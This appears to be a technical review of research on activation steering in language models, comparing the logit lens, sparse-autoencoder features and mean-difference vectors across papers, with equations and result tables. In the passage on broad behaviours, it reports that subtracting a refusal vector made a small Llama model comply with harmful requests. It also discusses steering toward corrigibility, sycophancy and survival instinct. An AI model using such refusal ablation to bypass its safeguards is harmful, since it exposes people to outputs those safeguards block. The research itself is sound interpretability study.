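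It is less clear whether the lens can predict which concepts are steerable. When Billa compared concepts whose prompts differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation between linear accuracy and steering effect was 0.18, which was not significant. Billa then wrote 25 controlled families of prompts, 24 of which were usable. Each family has two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with about 22 items per answer and the same four templates throughout. Across these families, the rank correlation between peak linear accuracy and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

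Many of the families are easy to predict. On Gemma, half had a peak accuracy of 0.1 or less, and steering never raised the target's probability by more than 0.024 in any of them. Without these low-accuracy families, the correlation drops to 0.52 on Gemma and 0.50 on Pythia 2.8B, but only 12 and 9 families remain, so correlations of that size could easily be chance. On the other three models, the correlation stays between 0.84 and 0.93. Billa mostly attributes the difference to model size, but the 0.93 comes from Qwen2.5 1.5B, the smallest of the five. The lens is clearly good at identifying families that steering barely affects, but how well it ranks the rest seems to depend on the model.

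### Continent, parity and gender

The table shows some of Billa's results on Gemma. The last column is the target word's rank in the vocabulary when the vector alone goes through the final projection.

| Possible answers | Peak linear accuracy | Gain in probability | Vector length | Rank of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 | 112.5 | 3 |
| metal / wood | 0.375 | 0.167 | 132.8 | 1 |
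| solid / liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 | 117.2 | 1 |
| singular / plural | 0.142 | 0.050 | 38.4 | 1 |
| even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 | 13.9 | 15,198 |
| natural / artificial | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2.4 | 220,916 |

For continents, the vector points almost directly at the target word and steering works, as the theory predicts. The effect was much larger on Llama 3.1 8B, with a linear accuracy of 0.70 and a gain of 0.77.

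Parity has a higher linear accuracy than solids and liquids but barely steers at all. Billa's explanation is that the vector doesn't point at "odd", and the rank in the last column bears this out. (Billa's text gives slightly different figures for parity from the tables, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

Even the linear accuracy of 0.265 could come partly from a bias towards one of the two words, which Billa doesn't mention. When the two answers are equally common, a model that always outputs "even" gets half of the prompts right, whatever the number. No family on Gemma scored above 0.495, so this bias could account for part of any of these scores. The parity vector is also only an eighth as long as the continent vector, which suggests that Gemma's activations hardly differ between even and odd numbers. If Billa added the vectors at their original lengths, as the description implies,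 the parity intervention was also much weaker.

Gender is the other exception that Billa discusses. It has the highest linear accuracy on Gemma, and its vector correctly points at "she", but Billa reports a gain of only 0.012. Billa's explanation is that the model already gave "she" a probability of about 0.4. That can't be the whole explanation, because a baseline of 0.4 leaves room for a gain of 0.6, three times the largest gain of any family on Gemma. However, the full table of families lists the gain for gender as 0.151, which would make it the third most steerable of the 24 families rather than an exception. A clearer failure is "plant" versus "animal", which has nearly the same linear accuracy as gender but a gain of 0.038.

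It's hard to rule out another explanation for the overall correlation, because linear accuracy closely follows whether the model answers the prompt correctly. On the five original sets, linear accuracy was between 0.47 and 0.95 for prompts that Gemma got right and between 0 and 0.17 for those it got wrong. A family such as "ancient" versus "modern" may score zero just because Gemma wouldn't answer those prompts with either word, in which case a modest push towards one of them would also do little. Billa reports the small network's accuracy only for the five original sets, so it's unclear whether the families that couldn't be steered are absent from the model or present but unaligned.

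### Vectors that steer although the lens can't read them

Billa's theory predicts that mean-difference vectors fail at middle layers, and they did for one-word facts. Steering at layer 13 of Gemma changed nothing, but adding a "Paris" vector at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

Elsewhere, though, steering at middle layers works well. Bas and Novak steered personality traits at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. On the same model, Billa found that linear accuracy was zero for at least the first 70% of the layers, which includes layer 15.

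*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a starker mismatch for function vectors, which carry a task (such as naming a country's capital) rather than a particular answer. Adding the capital-city vector at layer 4 of a Llama base model produced the right capital 88% of the time. The logit lens ranked the right capital among its top ten words only 5.6% of the time, even at layer 32. Steering did at least as well as the lens for every task on every model in the study, the opposite of the paper's prediction.

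These results are probably compatible with Billa's if the vectors work in different ways. A vector added near the end of the network has to point at the answer, because few layers are left to transform it. A vector added at layer 4 can instead change what later layers compute, and those layers produce the answer. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) supports the claim about late layers. Its vectors switch a model from one tool to another. Each can be split into a part that points at the new tool's name in the output and a part orthogonal to it. At the last layer, the orthogonal part alone was much less effective than the whole vector.

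A more general version of Billa's idea takes the later layers into account. Let $F(x)$ be the log-probability of the desired answer as a function of the activation at the steered layer. For a small push of size $\varepsilon$ along a direction $d$, the average effect is approximately

$$\varepsilon\, d \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F(x)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ is computed back through every layer between the push and the output, while using the logit lens amounts to assuming that those layers do nothing. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used the gradient to predict the effects of steering with SAE features, and their predictions closely matched the measured effects of small pushes. Larger pushes are harder to predict because the gradient changes as the push grows.

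On this version, a direction needs to affect the rest of the model, whether or not it resembles a word. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested something similar by finding the directions with the most downstream influence at each layer and restricting linear classifiers to them. The restricted classifiers detected concepts nearly as well as unrestricted ones and steered much better, with median improvements of 118% on Gemma, 57% on Qwen, 23% on Mistral and 17% on Llama. The gains were largest in early and middle layers, where the logit lens is least useful. The restricted classifiers often steered about as well as mean-difference vectors, which suggests that averaging already finds directions with strong downstream influence.

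Steering can also fail on information that is present in the model, for a reason that has little to do with the output. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes failures in medical answers that a classifier could detect but adding a constant vector couldn't fix. About 88% of the difference between the two sides of the contrast set was shared with computations that the model needed for the task, and erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Steering along such a direction therefore interferes with the computations it is meant to correct.

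### What an SAE could add

Billa predicts that SAE features should be most useful when a concept is present but not aligned with the model's output, and should add little when it is aligned. Billa argues that unaligned concepts are encoded nonlinearly and that amplifying an SAE feature, a nonlinear method, could extract them. Billa considers Golden Gate Claude consistent with this prediction but does not test it.

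The argument has a gap, because clamping a single feature also moves the activations along a fixed direction. That feature's decoder direction passes through the same later layers and final projection as a mean-difference vector. If no fixed direction could steer towards a concept from a middle layer, clamping one feature couldn't either. Golden Gate Claude therefore shows that some fixed directions work, but it isn't evidence that averaging would have failed, because the bridge wasn't among the seven concepts on which Templeton and colleagues tried averaging.

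An SAE could still help by supplying a better direction. It learns its features from a large amount of unlabeled text, so a feature can be free of the accidental differences that a small contrast set introduces. A researcher could also use its nonlinear encoder to decide when to steer, for example by adding the direction only when some other feature is active.

Clamping several features at once goes beyond a constant vector in another way. If $S$ is the set of clamped features and $a_i$ the value chosen for each, the result is

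$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_{i \in S} \big(a_i - z_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

With two or more features, the direction of the push depends on which of them are already active. But this matters only when the chosen values are close to the features' natural range, which is far below the value used in the bridge demonstration.

The later layers are also nonlinear, but this affects both methods. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and measured how the logits changed in different contexts. Removing a given feature always moved the activation along the same line, but the logit changes rarely shared a single direction. Features involved in recalling which country a city is in had somewhat orderly effects, usually spread over several directions. Features involved in operations such as copying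 a word from the prompt had scattered effects, presumably because the word to be copied changes each time. A mean-difference vector added at layer 12 would pass through the same later layers, so this variability is not an advantage of SAEs.

No one seems to have tested Billa's prediction directly yet. That would require sorting concepts by regime and comparing both methods on each group. The closest evidence is about which SAE features steer well, and it mostly points against the prediction.

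### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, had already applied the logit lens to individual SAE features. They distinguish input features, which detect a pattern in the text the model reads, from output features, which influence the words it produces. Researchers usually choose a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so they can easily pick one that detects the concept but does nothing to make the model express it.

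Both of their scores start from the 20 tokens that rank highest when the feature's decoder direction goes through the final projection. Call this set $L$. For the input score, they take up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and collect the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without strongly amplifying the feature. In each run they find the token from $L$ that the model ranks highest. With $p$ for its probability, $r$ for its rank and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary,

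$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

Any token with substantial probability has a rank that is tiny compared with $|V|$, so the output score is essentially how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of its own words.

A feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A "hair" feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steered with it at the right strength, the model continued "She saw" with "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

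Few features have both high input scores and high output scores. Features with high input scores are typically in the first half of the network and those with high output scores in the last third, while features in between tend to score low on both. So the features that are easiest to steer with seem to be output-aligned already, whereas Billa expects SAEs to be most useful where concepts are not aligned. This isn't decisive, because a middle-layer feature could steer through the later layers without promoting any of the words in $L$, and Arad and colleagues' scores would not capture this effect.

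### How much filtering helps

Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores and counted how often words from $L$ appeared in the steered text. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 occurrences per text to 1.1–1.4 at the strictest threshold. Discarding features at random made no real difference. But this test is partly circular, since the output score measures whether the feature promotes the words in $L$.

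AxBench is a fairer test because a judge compares the text with a separate description of the concept. In Arad and colleagues' own runs on Gemma 2 9B, filtering raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 out of 2 at layer 20 (an 86% gain) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, relative to the lower SAE scores that AxBench originally published.

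Filtering also changes which concepts count toward the average steering score. AxBench assigns one feature to each concept at each layer, so when a feature fails the filter, its concept is dropped. The average can then rise even if no concept became easier to steer. A fair comparison would score mean-difference vectors on the same remaining concepts.

Two later studies disagree about whether the filter works on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and found that the filter helps on all three. They also proposed a cruder filter, which keeps the features that most change the model's confidence in its most likely next words, regardless of what those words are.

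| Model | No filter | Output score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The cruder filter did better on all three models even though it doesn't use the meaning of the words. Much of the problem may be that many features hardly affect the next word. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the best.

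Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found no benefit from the output-score filter on Gemma 2 2B. Judging from their figures, it did about 6% worse than no filter, averaged over different levels of strictness. They list several differences from Arad and colleagues' set-up, including the judge, the instructions and how the steering strength was chosen. They suggest that their smaller model is part of the reason, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues saw a gain on the same model.

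A feature could pass the filter and still fail the benchmark if what it promotes differs from what activates it. Liu, Li and colleagues also compared the two for 215 features and found that they matched in only 29.3% of cases. In 63.7%, the feature promoted something related but different. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. If its label is "tourism", a researcher who amplifies it may get text about particular beaches, which a judge looking for tourism might not accept. Their own filter, in which a language model considers both what activates a feature and what it promotes, scored 23.2% higher than using no filter.

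Guo and colleagues proved that activation patterns can't determine the effect of intervening on a feature. Ordinary text produces activations that vary only in certain directions. Two models could give identical outputs for all of those activations and still respond differently to a push in another direction, so no statistic computed from the activations and outputs can distinguish them. Features ranked highly by their activations may therefore have little effect on the output. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter of the size. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91–97% of cases, compared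 with 17–35% for linear probes.

### Behaviours without a one-word answer

The logit lens gives a clear score only when there is one correct next word, and sycophancy has no such word. A flattering reply can begin with "Absolutely", "Great" or "You", but so can an honest one. Most of the dispositions that researchers want to steer also lack a single correct next word.

Replacing a behaviour with a word that names it doesn't solve the problem, because a vector can make a model's writing gloomy without making the model say "negative". One of Billa's families is about whether things are "positive" or "negative", and on Gemma it had a linear accuracy of 0.131 and a gain of only 0.019. Sentiment is barely steerable by that measure, yet moods were the easiest class of concept for Davarmanesh and colleagues to steer with plain mean-difference vectors.

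A looser use of the lens can handle some of these cases. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) counted how many of the top ten tokens for its risky and safe behaviour vectors were related to risk or safety. Many were, including words for "caution" in several languages, and the share tended to be higher at layers where the vectors worked better. Vectors for the study's other tasks didn't produce recognisable words. Billa suggests similar extensions, such as adding up the probability of all the words that fit a concept or applying the lens at each step of a longer answer, but hasn't tested them systematically.

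Billa tested only one broad behaviour, refusal, on Llama 3.2 1B. Subtracting a refusal vector at layer 13 of 16 made the model comply with harmful requests. Across eight layers, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.945 with how well the direction separated 40 harmful prompts from 40 harmless ones, but this predictor did not use the logit lens.

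## The view that the estimated direction must match the true one

A mean-difference vector is estimated from a limited set of texts. Even if a model represents a concept along a direction that would work well for steering, the estimate may miss that direction because the average also includes other features. If most failures happen this way, they depend more on the texts chosen for the contrast than on the kind of concept or whether its direction affects the output.

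*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length among the things a difference between two averages can pick up. Some imbalance can remain even when researchers try to balance the two sides. Statisticians call an unintended difference that runs through the whole data set a confound.

### How a confound tilts the vector

Suppose that a model represents a concept along the direction $c$ and text length along the direction $u$, and that these directions are orthogonal and have length 1. The two sides of the contrast set differ by 1.0 along $c$, as intended, but also by 0.4 along $u$, because the texts that show the concept happen to be longer. The mean-difference vector is then $v = 1.0\,c + 0.4\,u$, and its cosine similarity with the concept is

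$$\cos(v, c) = \frac{1.0}{\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.4^2}} \approx 0.93$$

That is a good estimate. Moving the activation one unit along the concept also moves it 0.4 units along length, which might not be noticeable.

Now suppose that the concept appears on only one token in ten, as a landmark might, and that the researcher averages over all tokens. The difference along $c$ shrinks to 0.1. The confound affects every token and stays at 0.4:

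$$\cos(v, c) = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.4^2}} \approx 0.24$$

To move the activation one unit along the concept direction, the researcher has to multiply the vector by ten, which also moves it four units along the direction for response length. The model would probably become long-winded well before it mentioned the landmark.

This dilution is another reason averaging might suit dispositions better than landmarks, since a disposition affects nearly every token. But the averaging causes the dilution, not the concept itself, and the cosine returns to 0.93 if the researcher averages only over tokens where the landmark appears. This may partly explain why Davarmanesh and colleagues could raise their scores so much by reading the activations from a better token. An SAE mostly avoids the dilution because training adjusts a feature's decoder direction only on tokens where the feature fires.

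Random variation between texts also pulls the estimate away from the concept, but more examples reduce it. With $n$ independently chosen texts on each side, random variation adds roughly

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_P + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_N}{n}$$

to the squared length of $v$. Here $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_N$ are the covariance matrices of the activations on the two sides, and the trace adds up the variance in every dimension. If the noise is as large as the real difference at 100 texts per side, the cosine between the estimate and the real difference is about 0.71. It rises to 0.89 with 400 texts and to 0.995 with 10,000. But the real difference includes the confound, so the cosine with the concept itself approaches 0.93 in the first example and 0.24 in the second, however many texts the researcher adds.

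Real steering vectors settle quickly as examples are added. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis by Joschka Braun on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, vectors built from 150 pairs of examples usually had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. The 150 pairs came from the same 500, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it is. Noise is therefore a minor problem for contrast sets of a few hundred pairs, but a stable vector can still be wrong. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* warned that some vectors may work only through accidental features of the prompt template. For example, if the answer that shows the behaviour is usually "Yes", the vector will partly push the model towards saying yes.

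### Three measures of separation

Researchers can't compute the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one because they don't know the true one. Instead, they measure how cleanly the two sides of the contrast set separate.

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the squared length of the mean-difference vector with the total variance on the two sides:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_P + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_N}$$

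Directional agreement requires matched pairs. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, it is the average cosine between these differences and the vector:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\delta_i \cdot v}{\|\delta_i\|\,\|v\|}$$

The value is near 1 when every pair differs in the same direction, and near 0 when the pairs differ in all sorts of directions and $v$ resembles none of them.

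The discriminability index $d'$ (pronounced "d prime") uses only the position of each activation along $v$. If $p$ stands for the positions of the positive examples and $q$ for those of the negative ones, then

$$d' = \frac{|\operatorname{mean}(p) - \operatorname{mean}(q)|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\operatorname{var}(p) + \operatorname{var}(q)\big)}}$$

$d'$ is the gap between the two groups' means, measured in standard deviations. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a cut halfway between the means sorts 84% of the examples correctly when $d'$ is 2 and over 99% when it is 5. Unlike SNR, $d'$ is unaffected by variation in directions orthogonal to $v$.

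None of these measures can distinguish a concept from a confound. In the first example above, the confound raises $\|v\|^2$ from 1.00 to 1.16. If the variances stay the same, SNR rises by 16% while the cosine with the concept falls from 1 to 0.93. In the second example, the confound makes SNR 17 times as high while the cosine falls to 0.24. A high score shows that the two sides differ consistently, but the difference may not be the intended one.

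### Thirty-six behaviours on Llama 2

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) introduced directional agreement and $d'$ as predictors of how well steering works. They used multiple-choice questions about 36 behaviours and attitudes, built each vector from 250 pairs at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, and tested it on 500 other questions. They measured how much steering changed the logit difference between the two answers, and the share of questions on which it moved the model the wrong way.

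Steering backfired on about a third of the questions overall. The share ranged from 3% for the best behaviour to 50% for the worst. Steering had larger average effects and backfired on fewer questions for behaviours with higher directional agreement or a higher $d'$.

The effect sizes are weaker evidence than they look. Braun's thesis also reports that the typical individual difference $\delta_i$ is about twice as long as $v$ for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable ones, because differences that point in conflicting directions cancel in the average. If all the differences had the same length, directional agreement would equal the inverse of this ratio, so about 0.5 and under 0.25. Braun and colleagues added each vector at its own length, so behaviours with low agreement were usually steered less strongly, which would reduce the effect even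 if the direction were perfect.

The share of questions on which steering backfires is more convincing evidence. A small push in the right direction should still move most answers the right way, only less far. Steering backfires more often when agreement is low, which suggests that the direction itself is worse.

### Seven prompt formats, seven directions

Braun and colleagues also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven prompt formats. The formats varied in whether the prompt contained the answer, whether it began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it included five worked examples. For the same behaviour, vectors from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet vectors from each format steered about equally well on average, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one format were usually hard with the others.

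This counts against the idea that there is one true direction. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 can't both have a cosine above 0.73 with the same third direction. If their errors are unrelated, each would have a cosine of only about 0.26 with the true direction. If good steering required a close match, at least one format should have done clearly worse. Perhaps several directions can produce the same behaviour. Some of the difference between the vectors comes from where Braun and colleagues read the activations. In some formats the model is about to choose an answer, and in others the answer has already appeared and the model is about to write what follows it.

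Braun's thesis concludes that steering is unreliable mainly because the model doesn't represent some behaviours along a single direction, and that better training data can't fix this. That may be right for the 36 behaviours it tested, but it is a strong conclusion to draw from one model, one layer and one test format. Davarmanesh and colleagues' results for fears and love of a place show that how researchers extract a vector sometimes makes a very large difference.

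A confound in the prompt format can also inflate directional agreement. When the prompts began with an instruction and didn't contain the answer, ten pairs were enough to give a vector with a cosine above 0.95 to the full one for most behaviours, but these vectors didn't steer better. The directions probably agreed so closely because every positive prompt contained the same instruction and every negative prompt contained its opposite, so each pair differed in the same way even if the model's representation of the behaviour hadn't changed much.

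### Six models and a synthetic test

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested SNR and directional agreement much more widely. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets: 26 about personality and attitudes, five about truthfulness and seven about safety. They ran the tests on six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For every dataset and layer, they computed a steering vector from half of the questions and measured steerability on the other half. They defined steerability as the slope of the logit difference against steering strength.

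Across all models, datasets and layers, SNR had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for somewhat more than half of the variance. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Directional agreement did almost as well, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.82. Controlling for differences between datasets left the SNR correlation at 0.74, as did controlling for differences between layers. More elaborate descriptions of the geometry did worse. The intrinsic dimension of the differences (roughly, how many independent ways they vary) had correlations of at most 0.39.

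Vector length is also a concern here because Bhattarai and Alhanai added multiples of the unscaled vector. A longer vector should therefore give a steeper slope, and SNR has the squared length in its numerator. They tested the numerator separately on the 26 personality datasets.

| Model | Squared length alone | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.80 |
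| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | 0.65 |

On Qwen and Gemma, length alone predicts much of the slope, so some of SNR's success there may reflect a stronger push. But SNR also works well on the Llama models, where length alone predicts almost nothing, so dividing by the variance clearly improves the prediction.

Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations with a known true direction to find out what SNR detects. They generated dictionaries of overlapping features in spaces of 512 to 5,120 dimensions, with up to 100 times as many features as dimensions. Each activation combined one target feature with 20 to 120 randomly chosen background features. They computed a mean-difference vector from 400 pairs, in which the target was somewhat stronger on the positive side than on the negative side, and measured the vector's cosine with the true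 direction. They repeated this 6,000 times with different settings.

SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with that cosine. Its correlation was only −0.33 with the number of active background features and −0.01 with the greatest overlap between features. Bhattarai and Alhanai conclude that SNR predicts steering because it reflects how well the vector has recovered the true direction, not because steerable concepts have a sparser or less crowded representation.

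The test supports less than that, because Bhattarai and Alhanai drew the background features in the same way for both sides. Only the target differed systematically, and the vector's only source of error was random noise. SNR measures signal relative to noise, so with 400 pairs every time, a high correlation was close to inevitable. If one background feature had also been stronger on the positive side, SNR would have risen and the cosine with the target would have fallen. The test also includes no model layers after the activations, so it can't show whether overlapping features cause trouble once the vector has changed what the remaining layers compute.

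### Choosing a layer with d′

Separation has a practical use even if it can't identify confounds. A researcher who has recorded activations at every layer can compute $d'$ for each layer without running the model again. Hundia and colleagues tested whether $d'$ could replace the usual search for a good layer. For each of five behaviours on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, they tried 22 layers at five strengths, which took 110 runs. They then checked how much of the best improvement they would have found by trying only the layers with the highest $d'$.

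On multiple-choice questions, the single layer with the highest $d'$ gave a median of 83% of the best improvement. Trying the three layers with the highest $d'$ and keeping the one that did best on validation questions gave 97%, with 15 runs instead of 110. Hundia and colleagues compared this only with the full search, so it isn't clear how much better $d'$ is than a fixed rule such as trying three layers near the middle.

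In open-ended text, the result depended on which tokens they used to build the vector.

| Activations used for the vector | Top layer | Top three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Some misses were large despite these medians. When the activations came from just before the response, the layer with the highest $d'$ scored 0.44 for hallucination on Llama, while the best layer scored 0.97.

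Differences in $d'$ between behaviours also seem to matter. On multiple-choice questions, the highest $d'$ at any layer was roughly 5 to 10 for hallucination, corrigibility and myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), but only 1.7 to 2.5 for sycophancy and survival instinct. On Gemma 2 9B, steering at the best layer raised accuracy on the first three behaviours from below 0.45 to between 0.92 and 0.98. Accuracy reached only 0.84 for survival instinct and was slightly lower for sycophancy.

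Hundia and colleagues then tried to predict whether steering had worked on individual examples. They ran the steered model's output through the unsteered model and checked on which side of the midpoint along $v$ the resulting activation fell. For the three behaviours with high $d'$, this predicted almost perfectly whether the multiple-choice answer showed the behaviour, with a correlation of 0.92 to 1.00. For the other two, the predictions were close to chance. In open-ended text, the predictions worked for some combinations of behaviour, model and token choice and failed for others, with no clear pattern. An answer letter gives a single clean activation to check, whereas a long response can begin flatteringly and end honestly. $d'$ is therefore useful for choosing where to steer, but not reliable for checking whether a given steered text came out as intended.

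### Bas and Novak found no link

Bas and Novak found a correlation of −0.045 between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours. With that sample size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.32 to 0.24. This whole range is well below the 0.64 that Bhattarai and Alhanai found for SNR on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, after controlling for layer.

The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the difference. Bas and Novak steered at layer 15. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's results for this model, steering worked best at layer 13, and SNR predicted it best at layer 15.

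The choice of measure is a much better explanation. Bas and Novak used the raw difference between positive and negative examples without dividing it by the spread. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's table, the raw squared length has a correlation of −0.03 on this model, almost exactly what Bas and Novak found, but its rank correlation was 0.49, compared with −0.12 in Bas and Novak's data. It is also unclear what Bas and Novak measured, because they describe the separation as a difference in activations in one place and in trait scores in another. If they used trait scores, their result is unrelated to the geometry of activations.

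Bas and Novak also used a different outcome measure. They had a judge rate open-ended responses and took the average rating after steering, rather than the change that steering produced. A behaviour that Llama shows without steering would score high even if its vector had no effect. This alone could hide a moderate correlation.

Another of Bas and Novak's findings fits the estimation view well. As they added examples to the contrast set, the raw difference between the two sides shrank, but steering improved and the model tolerated stronger pushes. Noise makes a vector from a small sample too long, by the amount in the formula above, so we would expect the vector to shrink as the estimate improves. Bas and Novak instead took the result as more evidence that separation doesn't matter.

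### Accurate classifiers at layers that don't steer

It is harder to explain away Billa's finding that linear classifiers were over 93% accurate even at layers where steering did nothing.

The rarity of Billa's target answers is part of the explanation, and another part is that accuracy is a coarse measure. For two equally common, normally distributed groups, a $d'$ of 3 already gives 93% accuracy, so accuracy can rise only a little more even if $d'$ doubles or triples.

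Training a classifier can also produce any direction that separates the groups, which may be quite different from the difference between their averages. In Braun's thesis, linear discriminant analysis separated the groups completely even for behaviours that hardly steered. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the analysis used 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions. With so few points in so many dimensions, some direction will almost always separate the groups perfectly, however they are labelled.

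Even so, a good estimate probably isn't enough. At an early layer, the activations may clearly represent which city the prompt mentions before the model has computed the answer. A researcher could recover a real direction accurately and still find that pushing along it doesn't change the output. Bhattarai and Alhanai's results suggest this is unusual for personality, truthfulness and safety questions, since separation and steerability tend to rise and fall together across layers. Billa's prompts asked for one-word facts, where the distinction between the input and the answer is sharper. Unlike the logit lens, $d'$ also works for behaviours without a one-word answer.

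### Why the vector can't simply go through an SAE

Unwanted features can't be removed from a mean-difference vector by feeding it into an SAE and deleting them, because the encoder has a bias and can't output negative numbers. Mayne and colleagues showed this with their corrigibility vector.

Activations on random text are strongly negative in the direction of feature 4888, which seemed to dominate that vector. The encoder adds a bias of 86.20 to cancel this. A mean-difference vector lacks this constant negative component, so the bias alone makes the feature appear active.

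Negative weights can also turn into false positives. Feature 14004 fires strongly on the negative corrigibility prompts and not on the positive ones, so the vector should subtract it. The encoder can't represent a negative weight, so it gives the feature a value of zero. But feature 3517 points in nearly the opposite direction, with a cosine of −0.82, so subtracting one unit of feature 14004 also moves the vector 0.82 units along feature 3517. The encoder therefore shows feature 3517 as active, although it rarely fires on either set of prompts. A researcher who deleted the features that seemed irrelevant could easily remove part of the concept and leave the confound in place.

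Earlier attempts at this had mixed results, and Mayne and colleagues think these two problems may explain why. In one attempt, a vector for translating English into Spanish worked much worse after an SAE reconstructed it. In another, removing features that looked irrelevant sometimes improved steering.

### Amplifying the features that separate the two sides

Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding each text's activation before subtracting, which avoids both problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They scored each feature by dividing the difference between its average activations on the two sides by the sum of its variances. They then multiplied the activations of the top $k$ features by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100, decoded the result, added back the reconstruction error, and computed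 the mean difference as usual.

Although they call this denoising, it doesn't remove anything. If $S$ is the set of selected features, the new vector is

$$v' = v + (m - 1)\sum_{i \in S} \big(\bar{z}_i^{\,P} - \bar{z}_i^{\,N}\big)\, d_i$$

The noise is still in $v$, but the selected features now outweigh it. As $m$ grows, $v'$ approaches a vector made only of the selected features, so the method covers the range from a dense vector to a sparse one.

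In the example where the landmark differed by 0.1 and the confound by 0.4, if the method selects only the landmark's feature and uses $m = 10$, the differences become 1.0 and 0.4, and the cosine rises from 0.24 to 0.93. If it selects both features, both differences grow by the same factor and the cosine stays at 0.24. The score is higher for features that differ consistently between the two sides, as a confound does. The method should therefore be good at suppressing random variation but much worse at removing a confound.

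Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts with 50 prompts each. The table gives the increase in the percentage of outputs that showed the intended behaviour, compared with no steering.

| Concept | Llama 3.1 8B, plain | Llama 3.1 8B, with SAE | Gemma 2 2B, plain | Gemma 2 2B, with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 | 6 | 8 |
| Myopic reward | 12 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
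| Positive Amazon reviews | 38 | 44 | 12 | 12 |
| Left-leaning political speech | 20 | 36 | 16 | 16 |
| Positive tweets | −2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

They summarise the gains as 4 to 16%, though corrigibility on Llama gained only two points, which is one prompt out of 50. Apart from political speech, no concept on either model gained more than three prompts. On Llama they tried seven values of $k$ and five values of $m$. They mention one set of texts for building the vectors and another for testing them, but no third set for choosing $k$ and $m$. If they chose these values using the test prompts, that choice alone could produce small gains like these. On Gemma, where they tried only two values of $k$, the results hardly improved.

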